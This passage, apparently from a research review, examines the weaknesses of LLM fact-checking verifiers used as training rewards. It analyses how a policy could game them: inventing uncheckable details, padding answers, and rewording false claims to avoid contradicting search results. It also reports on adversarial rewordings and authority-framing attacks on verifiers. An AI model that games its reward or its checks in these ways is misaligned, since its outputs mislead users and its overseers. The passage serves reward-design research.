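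Judges accepted fewer of the ambiguous examples when given stricter instructions and worked examples. The rates in the table come from SAFE's instructions, which allow a judge to accept a statement that the document strongly implies but doesn't state. Seo and colleagues also tried instructions to reject any statement with information missing from the document, together with nine worked examples. With these, o1 accepted 60% of the ambiguous examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 39%. o1's score on ClearFacts rose to 88.7, the highest of any model. The researchers credit the worked examples, but they changed the rules at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

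### What a cheap judge misses

Training on a dataset the size of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' would require about 370,000 verdicts, at VeriScore's average of 23 claims per response. That volume makes small verifiers attractive, and Seo and colleagues note that earlier work on training for factuality relied on them. Tian and colleagues, for instance, used a fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters.

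A small verifier does nearly as well as a large model on simple claims. MiniCheck was only three or four points behind o1 prompted with worked examples on most of the ClearFacts material. But it was more than 10 points behind on Hover, where the verifier has to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and more than 15 behind on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other complex formats.

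To check that the engineer of the Hallam Skerry lighthouse also built the pier at Orrin Bay, for example, a judge has to find the engineer's name in one passage and look for it in another. If it only checks that both passages mention an engineer, it may accept the claim. We can't tell from the scores whether MiniCheck's errors on such claims were mostly false accepts or false rejects. In training, false accepts would reward the policy for inventing connections between real facts, and false rejects would teach it to avoid connecting facts at all.

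Part of the weakness comes from the training data. Seo and colleagues generated 25,200 examples that require several steps and added them to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter verifier. Its score on ClearFacts rose from 81.1 to 83.8, and most of the improvement came from Hover and CoverBench.

### Which way do judges err?

Verifiers differ in whether they lean toward accepting or rejecting claims. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five verifiers on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages. The table shows the false-accept rate *a*, the false-reject rate *b* and Youden's index *J*, calculated from these results.

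| Verifier | *a* | *b* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| OpenScholar's citation checker | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| RAGAS | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

AttrScore accepts nearly half of the unsupported claims, while DeBERTa rejects three quarters of the supported ones. Yet Goo and colleagues found that these two and GPT-4o were about equally good at giving supported claims higher scores than unsupported ones. The three differ mainly in how high a claim must score to pass. Leniency is therefore partly a setting the designer can change, though a stricter verifier also rejects more true claims.

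AttrScore has the highest *J* of the five, so it would be the best reward if errors were random. But a policy that can influence which unsupported claims the verifier accepts would have far more to exploit in AttrScore than in DeBERTa.

Two verifiers can also give very different results on the same text. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, ran MiniCheck and a language-model judge on 2,000 claims. MiniCheck found 28.8% of the claims unsupported, compared with 11.0% for the judge. Without human labels, we can't tell which was more accurate.

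Other evidence suggests that language models tend to agree with whatever they judge. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models whether feedback on students' Python programs was valid. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but identified less than 25% of the invalid feedback as invalid. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with those rates would still be right about 91% of the time, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the problem. The task differs from claim checking, though, because the models had to work out what a program does, with no passage to settle the question.

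Thakur and colleagues studied a closer task. At TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems, GPT-4o and human assessors judged the same 6,742 pairs of answer sentences and cited passages. GPT-4o chose "no support" for 1,211 pairs and the humans for 2,338, but part of GPT-4o's apparent leniency was due to human carelessness. When another person re-examined a sample of the disagreements, they sided with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the original assessor in 31%. These figures are for assessors who had not seen GPT-4o's verdicts. Some assessors had overlooked a supporting sentence in the middle of a passage.

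The clearest pattern is that verifiers accept claims their evidence doesn't address more often than claims it contradicts. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven language models the full text of New York court decisions and asked them to check short claims about each one. The best models reached 97% accuracy, but the seven together accepted 15.4% of the claims that the decision didn't address and only 4.3% of those that it contradicted. References to plausible precedents that the court never cited caused the largest drop in accuracy.

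In *JuryProbe* (2026), judges with access to a reference text accepted all 300 correct claims and 42 of 300 corrupted ones. The reference neither mentioned nor contradicted the additions that made those 42 claims wrong, and the judges were mainly checking whether claims were consistent with the reference.

In the court experiment, an invented detail was more than three times as likely to pass as a contradicted one. A policy that switched from contradicted claims to invented ones would therefore receive more reward from the same judge while being just as unreliable.

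Several other studies found few false accepts. In an audit by Amatya and colleagues, human reviewers agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators checked 70 of a judge's verdicts on whether a quotation supports a clinical claim. Both agreed with all 30 "fully supported" verdicts, and whenever they disagreed with the judge, the judge had been stricter. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash flagged all 46 claims that one annotator considered unsupported, and GPT-5.2 flagged 45 of them. GPT-5.2 also flagged 12 claims that another annotator accepted, apparently because its instructions included a separate category for overstated claims.

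*Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a judge that checked answers to legal questions against official answers. The judge accepted about 3% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the right ones, often because they were not specific enough.

These judges had easier conditions than a verifier in training usually has. The clinical judge saw a short quotation and the legal judge had an official answer, whereas a training verifier gets whatever its search finds. The samples are also small, and a judge that makes no mistakes in 30 acceptances could still be wrong in as many as 10% of the claims it accepts. Still, the results show that language models do not simply accept everything. With a capable model, clear criteria and relevant evidence, false rejects seem to be the more common error.

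All of these tests, however, used text that nobody had trained to pass the judge.

### The same claim in other words

A verifier's verdict can depend on how a claim is worded. *Deceive-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewording claims cut the accuracy of search-enabled fact-checkers from 78.7% to 53.7%.

Such figures can mislead if the rewording also changes the claim's meaning. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether a reworded false claim was still the same false claim. Two language models reworded 400 claims that Wikipedia contradicts, and two verifiers then judged the new versions against the original evidence.

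One of the claims was that the film *Reign Over Me* dates from 2010, although the evidence gives 2007. The verifier accepted rewordings of this claim by both Mistral-7B and GPT-4.1. Mistral-7B's version corrected the year but added a new error about when filming took place, while GPT-4.1's version kept 2010. Only GPT-4.1 therefore got the verifier to accept the original false claim.

Cen and colleagues separated the two cases by breaking each claim into its basic facts and using software to check whether the new version still implied all of them. The difference was large in some settings. Against a verifier built on the 7-billion-parameter model Gemma, one set of rewordings succeeded for 294 claims (78.4%), but only one of those successes (0.27% of all claims) left the false claim intact. Across all the settings, at most 8.8% of the false claims got past this verifier intact.

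The other verifier, built on the older and smaller model BERT, was much easier to fool. In one setting, rewording got 51.7% of the false claims past it without changing their meaning.

Common similarity measures didn't reveal the problem. Another set of rewordings succeeded against the Gemma verifier for 41.1% of the claims. Filtering for similar meaning only lowered this to 40.3%, even though just 2.1% had kept the false claim. In a sample of 400, the check by Cen and colleagues agreed with human annotators 87.5% of the time, but about a fifth of the rewordings it passed had changed the claim, so the true success rates may be even lower.

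For someone testing a verifier, a rewording that removes the error is a failed attack, but a policy in training is rewarded whenever the verifier accepts the claim, whether or not the error remains. If the policy replaces "the lighthouse opened in 1871" with "the lighthouse opened in the nineteenth century", the claim becomes true and the verifier is right to accept it. The policy no longer states a falsehood, but it is less informative. The gap that Cen and colleagues measured suggests that, at least with the Gemma verifier, it is often much easier to change a false claim than to get it accepted intact.

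The text around a claim can also affect the verdict. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,738 claims from Japanese chatbot answers. Human annotators had found that the evidence supported 53% of them. LLM-jp-4, a small open model, marked 54% as supported when given only a claim and the relevant passage. That rose to 93% when it was also given the question and the full answer, even though its instructions told it to judge only the claim and use the added text to work out what words like "it" referred to.

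Niwa and colleagues suggest that the model treated the surrounding answer as evidence. The three other small open models showed a similar bias, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed comparatively little. A small verifier might therefore be more lenient when it reads whole responses than when it is tested on isolated claims, and a policy could gain reward by surrounding a weak claim with text that makes it sound plausible.

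All six models were also 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary claims, although for three of them the difference could be due to chance. Supplementary claims outnumbered direct answers by about five to two, so a reward that averages over all claims would depend mostly on the supplementary ones.

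## What reward does a claim earn when the evidence is silent?

Even a judge that never misreads a passage needs a rule for claims that the passages don't mention. Suppose a policy writes that the last keeper of the Hallam Skerry lighthouse kept bees, and the verifier's search returns only pages about the tower. The claim may be true or false, and the designer must decide in advance what reward it earns. That decision affects what the policy learns to write about.

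The table shows the four possible cases, assuming that the sources are correct and the judge reads them correctly.

| Case | Example | Support-based reward | Contradiction-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and documented | Ada Renwick designed the lighthouse. | 1 | 1 |
| True and undocumented | The last keeper kept bees. | 0 | 1 |
| False and contradicted | The lighthouse opened in 1869. | 0 | 0 |
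| False and undocumented | The last keeper painted seabirds. | 0 | 1 |

Neither reward distinguishes the bees from the seabirds. A support-based reward treats both claims as false, and a contradiction-based reward treats both as true.

A claim is "undocumented" when the retrieved passages don't settle it, so the label depends on where the verifier looks. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported about two fifths of the claims the web supported, and the untrained model's factual precision fell from 35% to 14%. A contradiction-based reward would probably have risen, because a smaller source contains fewer statements that could contradict a claim.

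### What each rule encourages

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true and *d* the probability that the evidence settles it. Assume for simplicity that the evidence settles true and false claims equally often. The expected rewards are then

support-based: *p* × *d*

contradiction-based: 1 − (1 − *p*) × *d*

| Claim | *p* | *d* | Support-based | Contradiction-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably true, well-documented subject | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
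| Probably true, obscure subject | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Probably false, well-documented subject | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Probably false, obscure subject | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.86 |

A support-based reward gives more to a probably false claim about a well-documented subject than to a probably true but obscure one. This pushes the policy towards facts that many pages cover and away from obscure ones. A contradiction-based reward gives 0.86 to a probably false claim about an obscure subject, so the policy loses very little reward by inventing details about such subjects.

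On any given subject, though, both rules reward a true claim more than a false one by the same amount, *d*, so neither gives a stronger incentive to be truthful. Their formulas differ by 1 − *d*, the probability that the evidence is silent, so they differ in whether they reward the policy for moving to subjects that the evidence doesn't cover.

The question only partly limits which claims the policy can make. Amatya and colleagues quote a model's answer to a request for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa. The model wrote that it had found little about this person and described the famous soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead. The answer earned 0.67 for factual precision. Under a contradiction-based reward, the policy could stay on the subject and replace a checkable date with an anecdote the verifier can't check.

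Binary RAR magnifies this difference because an answer loses the whole reward if a single claim is contradicted. An answer with ten claims, each with an independent 30% chance of being false, earns the full reward 4% of the time if *d* is 0.9 and 54% of the time if *d* is 0.2. But Binary RAR gives no extra reward for additional claims, so leaving out a doubtful claim is at least as safe as replacing it with an anecdote. A reward equal to the share of uncontradicted claims lacks that protection, since each harmless addition raises the share. When Chen, Asai and colleagues tried such a reward, the model learned to add correct but less relevant statements.

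### Why Binary RAR checks only for contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that checking for contradictions reduces the noise from failed searches. If every retrieved document is irrelevant, all answers to a question get the same reward, so the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the bad search.

But a support-based reward has this property too, because irrelevant documents support no claims and every answer scores 0. The contradiction-based reward does better when a search partly succeeds. Suppose two answers about the lighthouse are entirely true, one describing the tower and the other its keepers, and the search finds only pages about the tower. A support-based reward gives the answer about the tower a higher score, while a contradiction-based reward gives both the same score. This difference matters because searches often cover some claims and miss others.

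The verifier's instructions also tell it not to count omissions as errors, and an answer of "I don't know" earns 1. A correct answer, an admission of ignorance and an undocumented invention therefore all earn the same. According to the formula for the best solution under a KL penalty, training multiplies the shares of all three by the same factor. Here is how that might work for one question, with invented starting shares and a small β:

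| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True | 30% | 50% |
| "I don't know" | 10% | 17% |
| False and contradicted | 40% | about 0% |
| False and undocumented | 20% | 33% |

The share of false answers falls from 60% to 33%, but false answers that the evidence can't expose become more common, and they are the only false answers left. Real training won't follow the formula exactly, because what the policy learns on one question also changes its answers to others.

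### What the stored pages can expose

Binary RAR's stored pages come from searches that used a reference answer to each question. The questions are from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models. The reference answer is apparently the chatbot's original reply, so it may contain errors. Chen, Asai and colleagues dropped questions with too few pages because sparse evidence often can't support a reliable check. During training, a keyword search picks eight passages of about 512 tokens (word fragments) each from the stored pages.

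Nobody has measured which false claims these pages miss, but the method suggests they should work best when the policy gives a wrong value for something in the reference answer. If the reference answer includes the year the lighthouse opened, the search will probably find a page with the correct year. The pages will often cover other details too, since a history of the lighthouse contains more than a short answer about it.

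However, a page contradicts a claim only if it contains something incompatible with it. A lighthouse has only one opening year, so a page that gives 1874 contradicts a claim that it opened in 1869. Pages usually contain nothing incompatible with an invented event. If the policy writes that Ada Renwick quarrelled with the harbour board over the cost of the lamp, hardly any page will contradict it, and storing more pages would help little. The policy could therefore protect its reward by writing fewer dates and numbers and more anecdotes.

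Dropping questions with few pages loses little training signal, because nearly every answer to them would have earned 1. But the policy then gets no practice on subjects with little evidence, so its behaviour there depends on what it learned elsewhere. A policy that learned to leave out anything it is unsure of should do the same on obscure subjects, but one that learned which kinds of detail the pages usually cover may invent details freely where the pages cover little.

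### Have trained models invented more undocumented detail?

The published results don't directly show what reward a claim earns when the evidence is inconclusive. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a verification prompt with separate labels for contradicted and inconclusive claims, but their evaluation counted every unsupported claim as a hallucination.

By their count, Qwen3-8B wrote 30.0 claims per biography before training, of which 8.8 were correct, and 13.6 after training, of which 8.6 were correct. The trained model therefore made at most 5.0 undocumented false claims per biography, so training didn't lead it to invent large numbers of them. Undocumented claims may still have become a larger share of the remaining errors. Biographies also contain many dates and places, which are easy to contradict.

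*Only Say What You Know* compares the two kinds of reward on five models. On average, the evidence supported 59.5% of claims before training, 59.6% after training with a support-based VeriScore reward and 59.7% after training with Binary RAR. If Binary RAR had encouraged models to invent many more claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, its figure should have been lower than VeriScore's. But this is a weak test because neither reward changed the average much.

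A better test would count supported, contradicted and inconclusive claims separately before and after training, on obscure subjects as well as famous ones.

### A third verdict still needs a price

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, show how a verifier can keep silence separate from contradiction. They had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked samples against Wikipedia and a curated set of websites. Their judge labels each claim "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". Its instructions include the rule "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence" and three worked examples:

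- The claim is that a school was founded in 1920, and the evidence gives 1850. The verdict is "refuted".
- The claim is the same, but the evidence gives only the school's location and says that it offers art programs. The verdict is "insufficient".
- The claim is that the Bauhaus influenced the curriculum, and the evidence notes that there is no mention of this. The verdict is again "insufficient".

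The judge sometimes broke the rule, so Saeed and Razniewski added software that changes "refuted" to "insufficient" when the judge's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention". This changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts. A human expert then reviewed 33 Wikipedia-based verdicts of each kind and agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" verdicts but only 82% of the "refuted" ones. Errors thus remain in distinguishing passages that contradict a claim from those that merely fail to mention it, and a contradiction-based reward depends on that distinction.

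The articles spread outwards from one about the engineer Vannevar Bush, with each article's links providing subjects for new ones. Subjects further from the start were more obscure. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on subjects with a Wikipedia page:

| Links from the first article | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
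| 6 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

A support-based reward would fall from 0.85 to 0.56 per claim as the subjects become more obscure, while a contradiction-based reward would stay at about 0.99.

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model doesn't state more falsehoods about obscure subjects and that the evaluation can't verify the model's knowledge. Their rule that silence doesn't refute a claim can't justify this conclusion, because silence doesn't confirm a claim either. If Wikipedia contradicted only one false claim in ten, a refuted share of 1% would mean that 10% of all the claims were false.

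The third label also leaves open how to score the claims that receive it. In a random sample of these articles, GPT-5 mini scores 68.4% if "insufficient" claims count as failures, 97.1% if they are left out and 98.8% if they count as successes. Researchers who design rewards have made several different choices:

- **The same as a false claim.** *Features as Rewards* (2026) has a single label, "Not Supported", for statements that are incorrect or unverifiable. Baichuan-M3 likewise penalises uncertain claims as well as refuted ones.
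- **The same as a true claim.** Binary RAR does this.
- **Halfway between.** *FARCA* (2026) converts a verifier's score *h*, which runs from 0 to 1, into a reward of 2*h* − 1. Contradicted claims then earn close to −1, supported claims close to 1 and neutral ones 0.
- **No effect.** *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) trains customer-support agents partly on how much of a human operator's reply they cover. Only operator claims that the agent's own sources can verify count, so the agent loses nothing by leaving out the rest.

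The halfway reward works only if the verifier scores a claim near 0.5 when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it. A verifier trained only to separate supported from unsupported claims would probably score such a claim near 0, and the formula would then give it a reward of −1.

A calculation in *Only Say What You Know* helps compare these choices. If a true claim gains *u*₁, a false one loses *u*₂ and an omitted one earns nothing, stating a claim raises the expected reward when the claim's probability of being true exceeds *u*₂ ÷ (*u*₁ + *u*₂). With equal gains and losses, the threshold is 0.5.

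That calculation assumes that the verifier can always tell true claims from false ones. Now let a supported claim earn 1, a contradicted one −1 and an undocumented one *s*. Stating a claim then pays when

*d* × (2*p* − 1) + (1 − *d*) × *s* > 0

If *s* is 0, the threshold is 0.5 for every subject, however obscure. If *s* is −0.1, the threshold rises to only 0.51 for a well-documented subject (*d* = 0.9) but to 0.70 for an obscure one (*d* = 0.2). If *s* is −0.25, the policy gains nothing by stating a claim about the obscure subject, even when it is certain. If *s* is +0.1, the threshold for the obscure subject falls to 0.30, so the policy gains by stating some claims that are probably false.

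A value of 0 therefore looks like the natural choice only if the rewards for separate claims are added up. If they are averaged, a claim worth 0 lowers the score of an answer whose other claims are supported. And when *d* is small, a reward of 0 for silence gives the policy little reason to be careful, because it will rarely be rewarded for being right or penalised for being wrong.

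## How does search supply weak sources or pages that repeat the claim?

Many sources on the open web are wrong, and the verifier searches them using the claim's words, so a false claim tends to retrieve pages that make the same mistake. A better rule for handling evidence that doesn't address the claim would not fix this.

Suppose people say a drunken lighthouse keeper caused the wreck of the steamer *Marigold* at Hallam Skerry, but in fact the light burned all night and the ship's master misread his chart. A policy repeats this legend, and the verifier searches for "A drunken keeper caused the wreck of the Marigold at Hallam Skerry". The simplest kind of search would ignore common words such as "the" and favour pages that contain the other seven.

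| Page | Text | Words matched |
|---|---|---|
| Tourist site | "A drunken keeper caused the wreck of the Marigold at Hallam Skerry." | 7 |
| Travel blog that copied the tourist site | "At Hallam Skerry, a drunken keeper caused the Marigold wreck." | 7 |
| Machine-written list of haunted lighthouses | "Hallam Skerry is famous for its drunken keeper and the wreck of the Marigold." | 6 |
| Transcript of the official inquiry | "The lamp burned until dawn. The master of the Marigold had misread his chart." | 1 |

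If the legend is popular, pages like the first three fill all ten places in the search results, and the transcript never reaches the judge. The judge receives several passages that support the claim and none that contradict it, so it outputs "supported", which is a correct reading of the evidence it was given.

The evidence given to the judge doesn't show that the passages all come from one story. For example, the snippets that VeriScore passes on rarely include an author or a date, and they don't show that the blog copied the tourist site.

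Modern search engines also compare meanings, so they can match "steamer" with "ship". But a passage needed to check a claim may not resemble it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that the founder of a company called Acme was born in France. If the founder was born in Alder, checking the claim may require a passage saying that Alder is a city in France, which shares only the word "France" with the claim.

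They also measured how much accuracy drops when the evidence is harder to find. A 9-billion-parameter model checked 293 claims, first against small collections of passages selected by human annotators and then against full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower with the full collections. Systems that asked follow-up questions or chose their own searches didn't recover the loss. The result comes from one small model, and a stronger one might search better.

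For famous myths, search often finds pages that dispute the claim. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, notes that a search for "vaccines cause autism" inevitably returns pages that argue the opposite. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, searched Google for statements and their opposites and found considerable overlap between the two sets of results. Pages that debunk a myth usually repeat it first, so a search for the myth's words can find them too. The legend of the drunken keeper is harder to catch because it is too minor for anyone to have written a page debunking it.

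### Supported by a quotation and still false

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described this problem early. Its model, GopherCite, answered questions using Google Search and backed each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. Human raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it.

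When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page with the company's slogan, "it gives you wings". Raters accepted the answer as plausible and supported, although it is false. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

Both questions come from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. They found only 22.2% both truthful and informative when they judged the same answers without the quotations and against lists of correct and incorrect answers.

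Part of this gap comes from how raters applied the instructions, since their comments suggest they knew some of the supported answers weren't true. Menick and colleagues also point to a deeper cause, which is that a truthful answer has nothing to quote if no page states that Red Bull cannot make wings grow. GopherCite did correctly answer that people use all of their brain, because articles debunk the myth that 90% of it goes unused.

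A support-based reward has the same bias, because people rarely write that an advertising slogan is false or that a local legend never happened.

### How language models weigh conflicting pages

When a search returns evidence for both sides of a claim, the judge has to choose between them. Wan and colleagues studied this choice by giving models disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with one paragraph supporting each answer. They recorded which paragraph the model's answer agreed with, then edited the paragraphs to see how the answer changed.

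Adding a sentence saying the text was about the question made a paragraph win noticeably more often. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective made little difference or made it win less often. The models therefore responded mainly to relevance, which is a poor guide for a claim verifier because a page that repeats a false claim is highly relevant to it.

The models tested were from 2023 and included LLaMA-2 and GPT-4. Paragraphs that resembled the question more closely were more persuasive to every model except GPT-4. The researchers had also removed web addresses, dates and headings, so the models could not have recognised a reputable publisher.

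Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how a source's identity affects which claim a model prefers. They showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of a person, building or event, and attributed each table to a different source. The subjects and sources were invented so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Eleven of the 13 preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. All the models tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

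So language models do respond to a source's standing when the prompt states it. They respond to the statement, however, whether or not it is accurate:

- *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) told models how often a source had been right in the past. The higher the stated figure, the more often they followed the source's wrong answer. Results presented as the output of a lookup tool were particularly persuasive.
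- *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) added the words "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, this overturned between 45% and 88% of the trivia answers that had been correct.

A web page's author can easily call it verified. It is harder to convey how trustworthy the page really is, and models don't reliably act on that information. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models' confidence failed to reflect that a piece of evidence was unreliable.

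Telling a model to think about trustworthiness has helped only a little. *ConflictScore* (2026) measures how models handle conflicting evidence, treating all documents as equally reliable. In a small extra experiment, a model first assessed how trustworthy the documents were, and gpt-oss-20b's score on TruthfulQA rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

### When copies look like confirmation

Several pages that agree are strong evidence only if their authors reached the same conclusion separately. Suppose a page is three times as likely to make a claim when the claim is true as when it is false, and the claim starts with even odds. One page raises the odds to 3:1, or 75%. Three independent pages raise them to 27:1 (3 × 3 × 3), or 96%. If two of the three copied the first, the odds stay at 3:1. A judge that can't recognise the copies would treat all three pages as independent and be 96% confident when it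 should be 75% confident.

Schuster and colleagues tested whether repetition could outweigh a source's standing. They set one table from a government agency against a conflicting one from social media and varied how the second appeared:

| How the social media version appeared | Average shift in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Twice, from two different accounts | 34 points |
| Twice, from the same account | 30 points |
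| Once, with two accounts named above it | 6 points |

In the first two cases, the models switched from the government source to the social media one. Repeating one account's table had almost as much effect as adding a second account, while naming a second account without repeating the text had little effect. The models were therefore responding to repeated text much more than to the number of people behind it. Telling the models not to let repetition influence their answer weakened the effect but usually didn't restore their original preference.

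The models had to pick an answer without writing out their reasoning, and the copies were identical, so they would be easy to remove. Copies on the web are usually reworded. Naphade tested reworded copies with four models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, on yes-or-no questions such as "Is nuclear power considered renewable?" Each model first answered from memory and then read documents that argued against its answer. Different documents changed 63% to 68% of the answers, and rewordings of a single document changed 70% to 77%.

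The comparison is less one-sided than it appears from those figures. When different documents did change an answer, an average of 1.3 to 1.5 were enough, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 rewordings. But rewordings add very little information. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites other work in which duplicates and paraphrases barely improved accuracy, while a more varied set of documents improved it a great deal.

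Naphade also found that the first documents had the most influence. Search engines usually rank results by how well they match the query, so a page that repeats the claim may be more likely to be retrieved and may also have more influence because it is read early.

Under VeriScore's rule, a single search result that contradicts a claim should make the claim inconclusive. Pages that repeat the claim can defeat this rule by pushing the contradicting page out of the top ten results or by leading the judge to disregard it.

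### Pages that language models wrote

Language models have made it much easier to produce pages that repeat one another. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from a public web archive and corrected for errors in the software that detects machine-written text. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the sites most central in the web's network of links and 27.5% on the least central.

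A search engine doesn't pick pages at random, so these figures don't measure how many of its results are machine-written. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) came closer to measuring this by asking ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detector classified about 16% of the cited sources as machine-written. If a verifier's search results included such pages independently and at the same rate, 83% of sets of ten results would contain at least one.

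Search results may contain a higher share of machine-written text for the claims that are hardest to check. Large, well-connected sites often don't cover an obscure lighthouse, for example, which leaves smaller sites, where machine-written text is more common.

Machine-written pages can be accurate, but they pose a particular risk in training because the model that wrote a page may have learned the same falsehood as the policy. The page then appears to confirm the policy's claim independently, although both models learned it from the same older texts. How often this happens is unknown.

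Most tests of verifiers on machine-written evidence have used text designed to mislead the verifier. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that added fabricated articles from Grover, a 2019 text generator, to a fact-checker's collection. Accuracy fell as the number of fabricated articles grew. Claims that the original collection could not settle were especially vulnerable, presumably because no genuine evidence competed with the fabricated articles. Ordinary machine-written pages aren't designed to mislead a verifier, so each one probably does less harm, but there are far more of them.

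### Why verifiers search the web anyway

Restricting search to trusted collections might reduce these problems, but it would also exclude much that is true. If only a local historian's blog mentions that the last keeper of Hallam Skerry kept bees, a verifier restricted to encyclopedias can't support that claim. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, replacing web search with Wikipedia greatly reduced the number of supported claims.

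Menick and colleagues point out that even a trusted collection such as Wikipedia contains mistakes and biases, and that no approved list of sources would cover every claim of interest. The best place to search also depends on the kind of claim. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study in which a web-searching agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on claims derived from Wikipedia. This is expected, since Wikipedia already covers the claims derived from it but often lacks recent political statements.

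Web search makes a verifier less likely to reject true but little-known claims, but more likely to accept popular falsehoods. In training, the second error is the greater worry if the policy can learn which falsehoods are popular.

### How a policy influences its own evidence

A policy under such a verifier never touches the search engine. It does choose the names, terms and details in its claims, and those become the query. Here are four claims about the *Marigold*, with the pages from the earlier table that would match most of their words:

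| Claim | True? | Best-matching pages | Support-based reward | Contradiction-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drunken keeper caused the wreck of the Marigold. | No | Legend | 1 | 1 |
| A misread chart caused the wreck of the Marigold at Hallam Skerry. | Yes | Legend | 0 | 0 |
| The master of the Marigold misread his chart. | Yes | Inquiry | 1 | 1 |
| The Marigold's bell rang as the ship went down. | No | Legend | 0 | 1 |

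The second and third claims report the same fact. The second includes "caused", "wreck" and "Hallam Skerry", which appear on the pages that tell the legend, so the search favours those pages, which appear to contradict the claim. The third uses the inquiry's vocabulary, so the search retrieves the inquiry.

Even if the policy has no information about how the verifier searches, training reinforces the legend when some sampled answers repeat it and others give the true cause in words that retrieve the wrong pages. One error about a lighthouse matters little, but the policy may generalise from it. Widely repeated stories usually appear many times in a model's pretraining text, so the policy could learn to prefer the most frequent version of a story. This would improve accuracy for the many stories whose popular version is correct, but do harm where the popular version is wrong.

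The level of detail in a claim also affects how easily search can support it. The bell is invented and undocumented, so only the contradiction-based reward credits it. A vague claim, such as that a ship once sank near the lighthouse, is easy to support from almost any page about the place.

A claim's wording affects what a search finds. Liu and colleagues found that one search tool retrieved 90% of relevant documents for the original claims, but only 72.2% when the claims were rewritten in informal language. Replacing specific names with general terms ("university" for "Harvard University") or uncommon aliases also made searches worse. Such wording would usually lower a support-based reward, but with a contradiction-based reward it could protect a false claim by keeping the page that contradicts it out of the results.

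*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) provides the best evidence against a large effect. It studied HerO, a fact-checking system in which a language model writes imaginary articles about a claim and the system searches for documents that resemble them. For each of 500 claims, the model wrote one set of articles supporting the claim and another refuting it. Of the documents retrieved with either set, only 42% were retrieved with both. Yet the supporting articles raised the share of "supported" verdicts only from 28.4% to 32.4%, and the refuting articles hardly changed the totals.

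Different documents therefore often led to the same verdict, perhaps because they contained much the same information. More verdicts may have changed than the totals show, since changes in opposite directions would cancel out. The model also sometimes refused to write in support of a claim, which affected 94 of the 500 claims and may have weakened the test. Still, writing whole articles in favour of a claim should influence the verdict more than changing a few words in the claim. If the usual gain is only a few points, a policy would gain reward from its wording mainly on subjects where the available pages disagree.

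### What training runs have tested

Almost all of this evidence comes from static tests, in which no policy was learning from the verdicts. That includes the experiments on wording, copies, source labels and machine-written pages.

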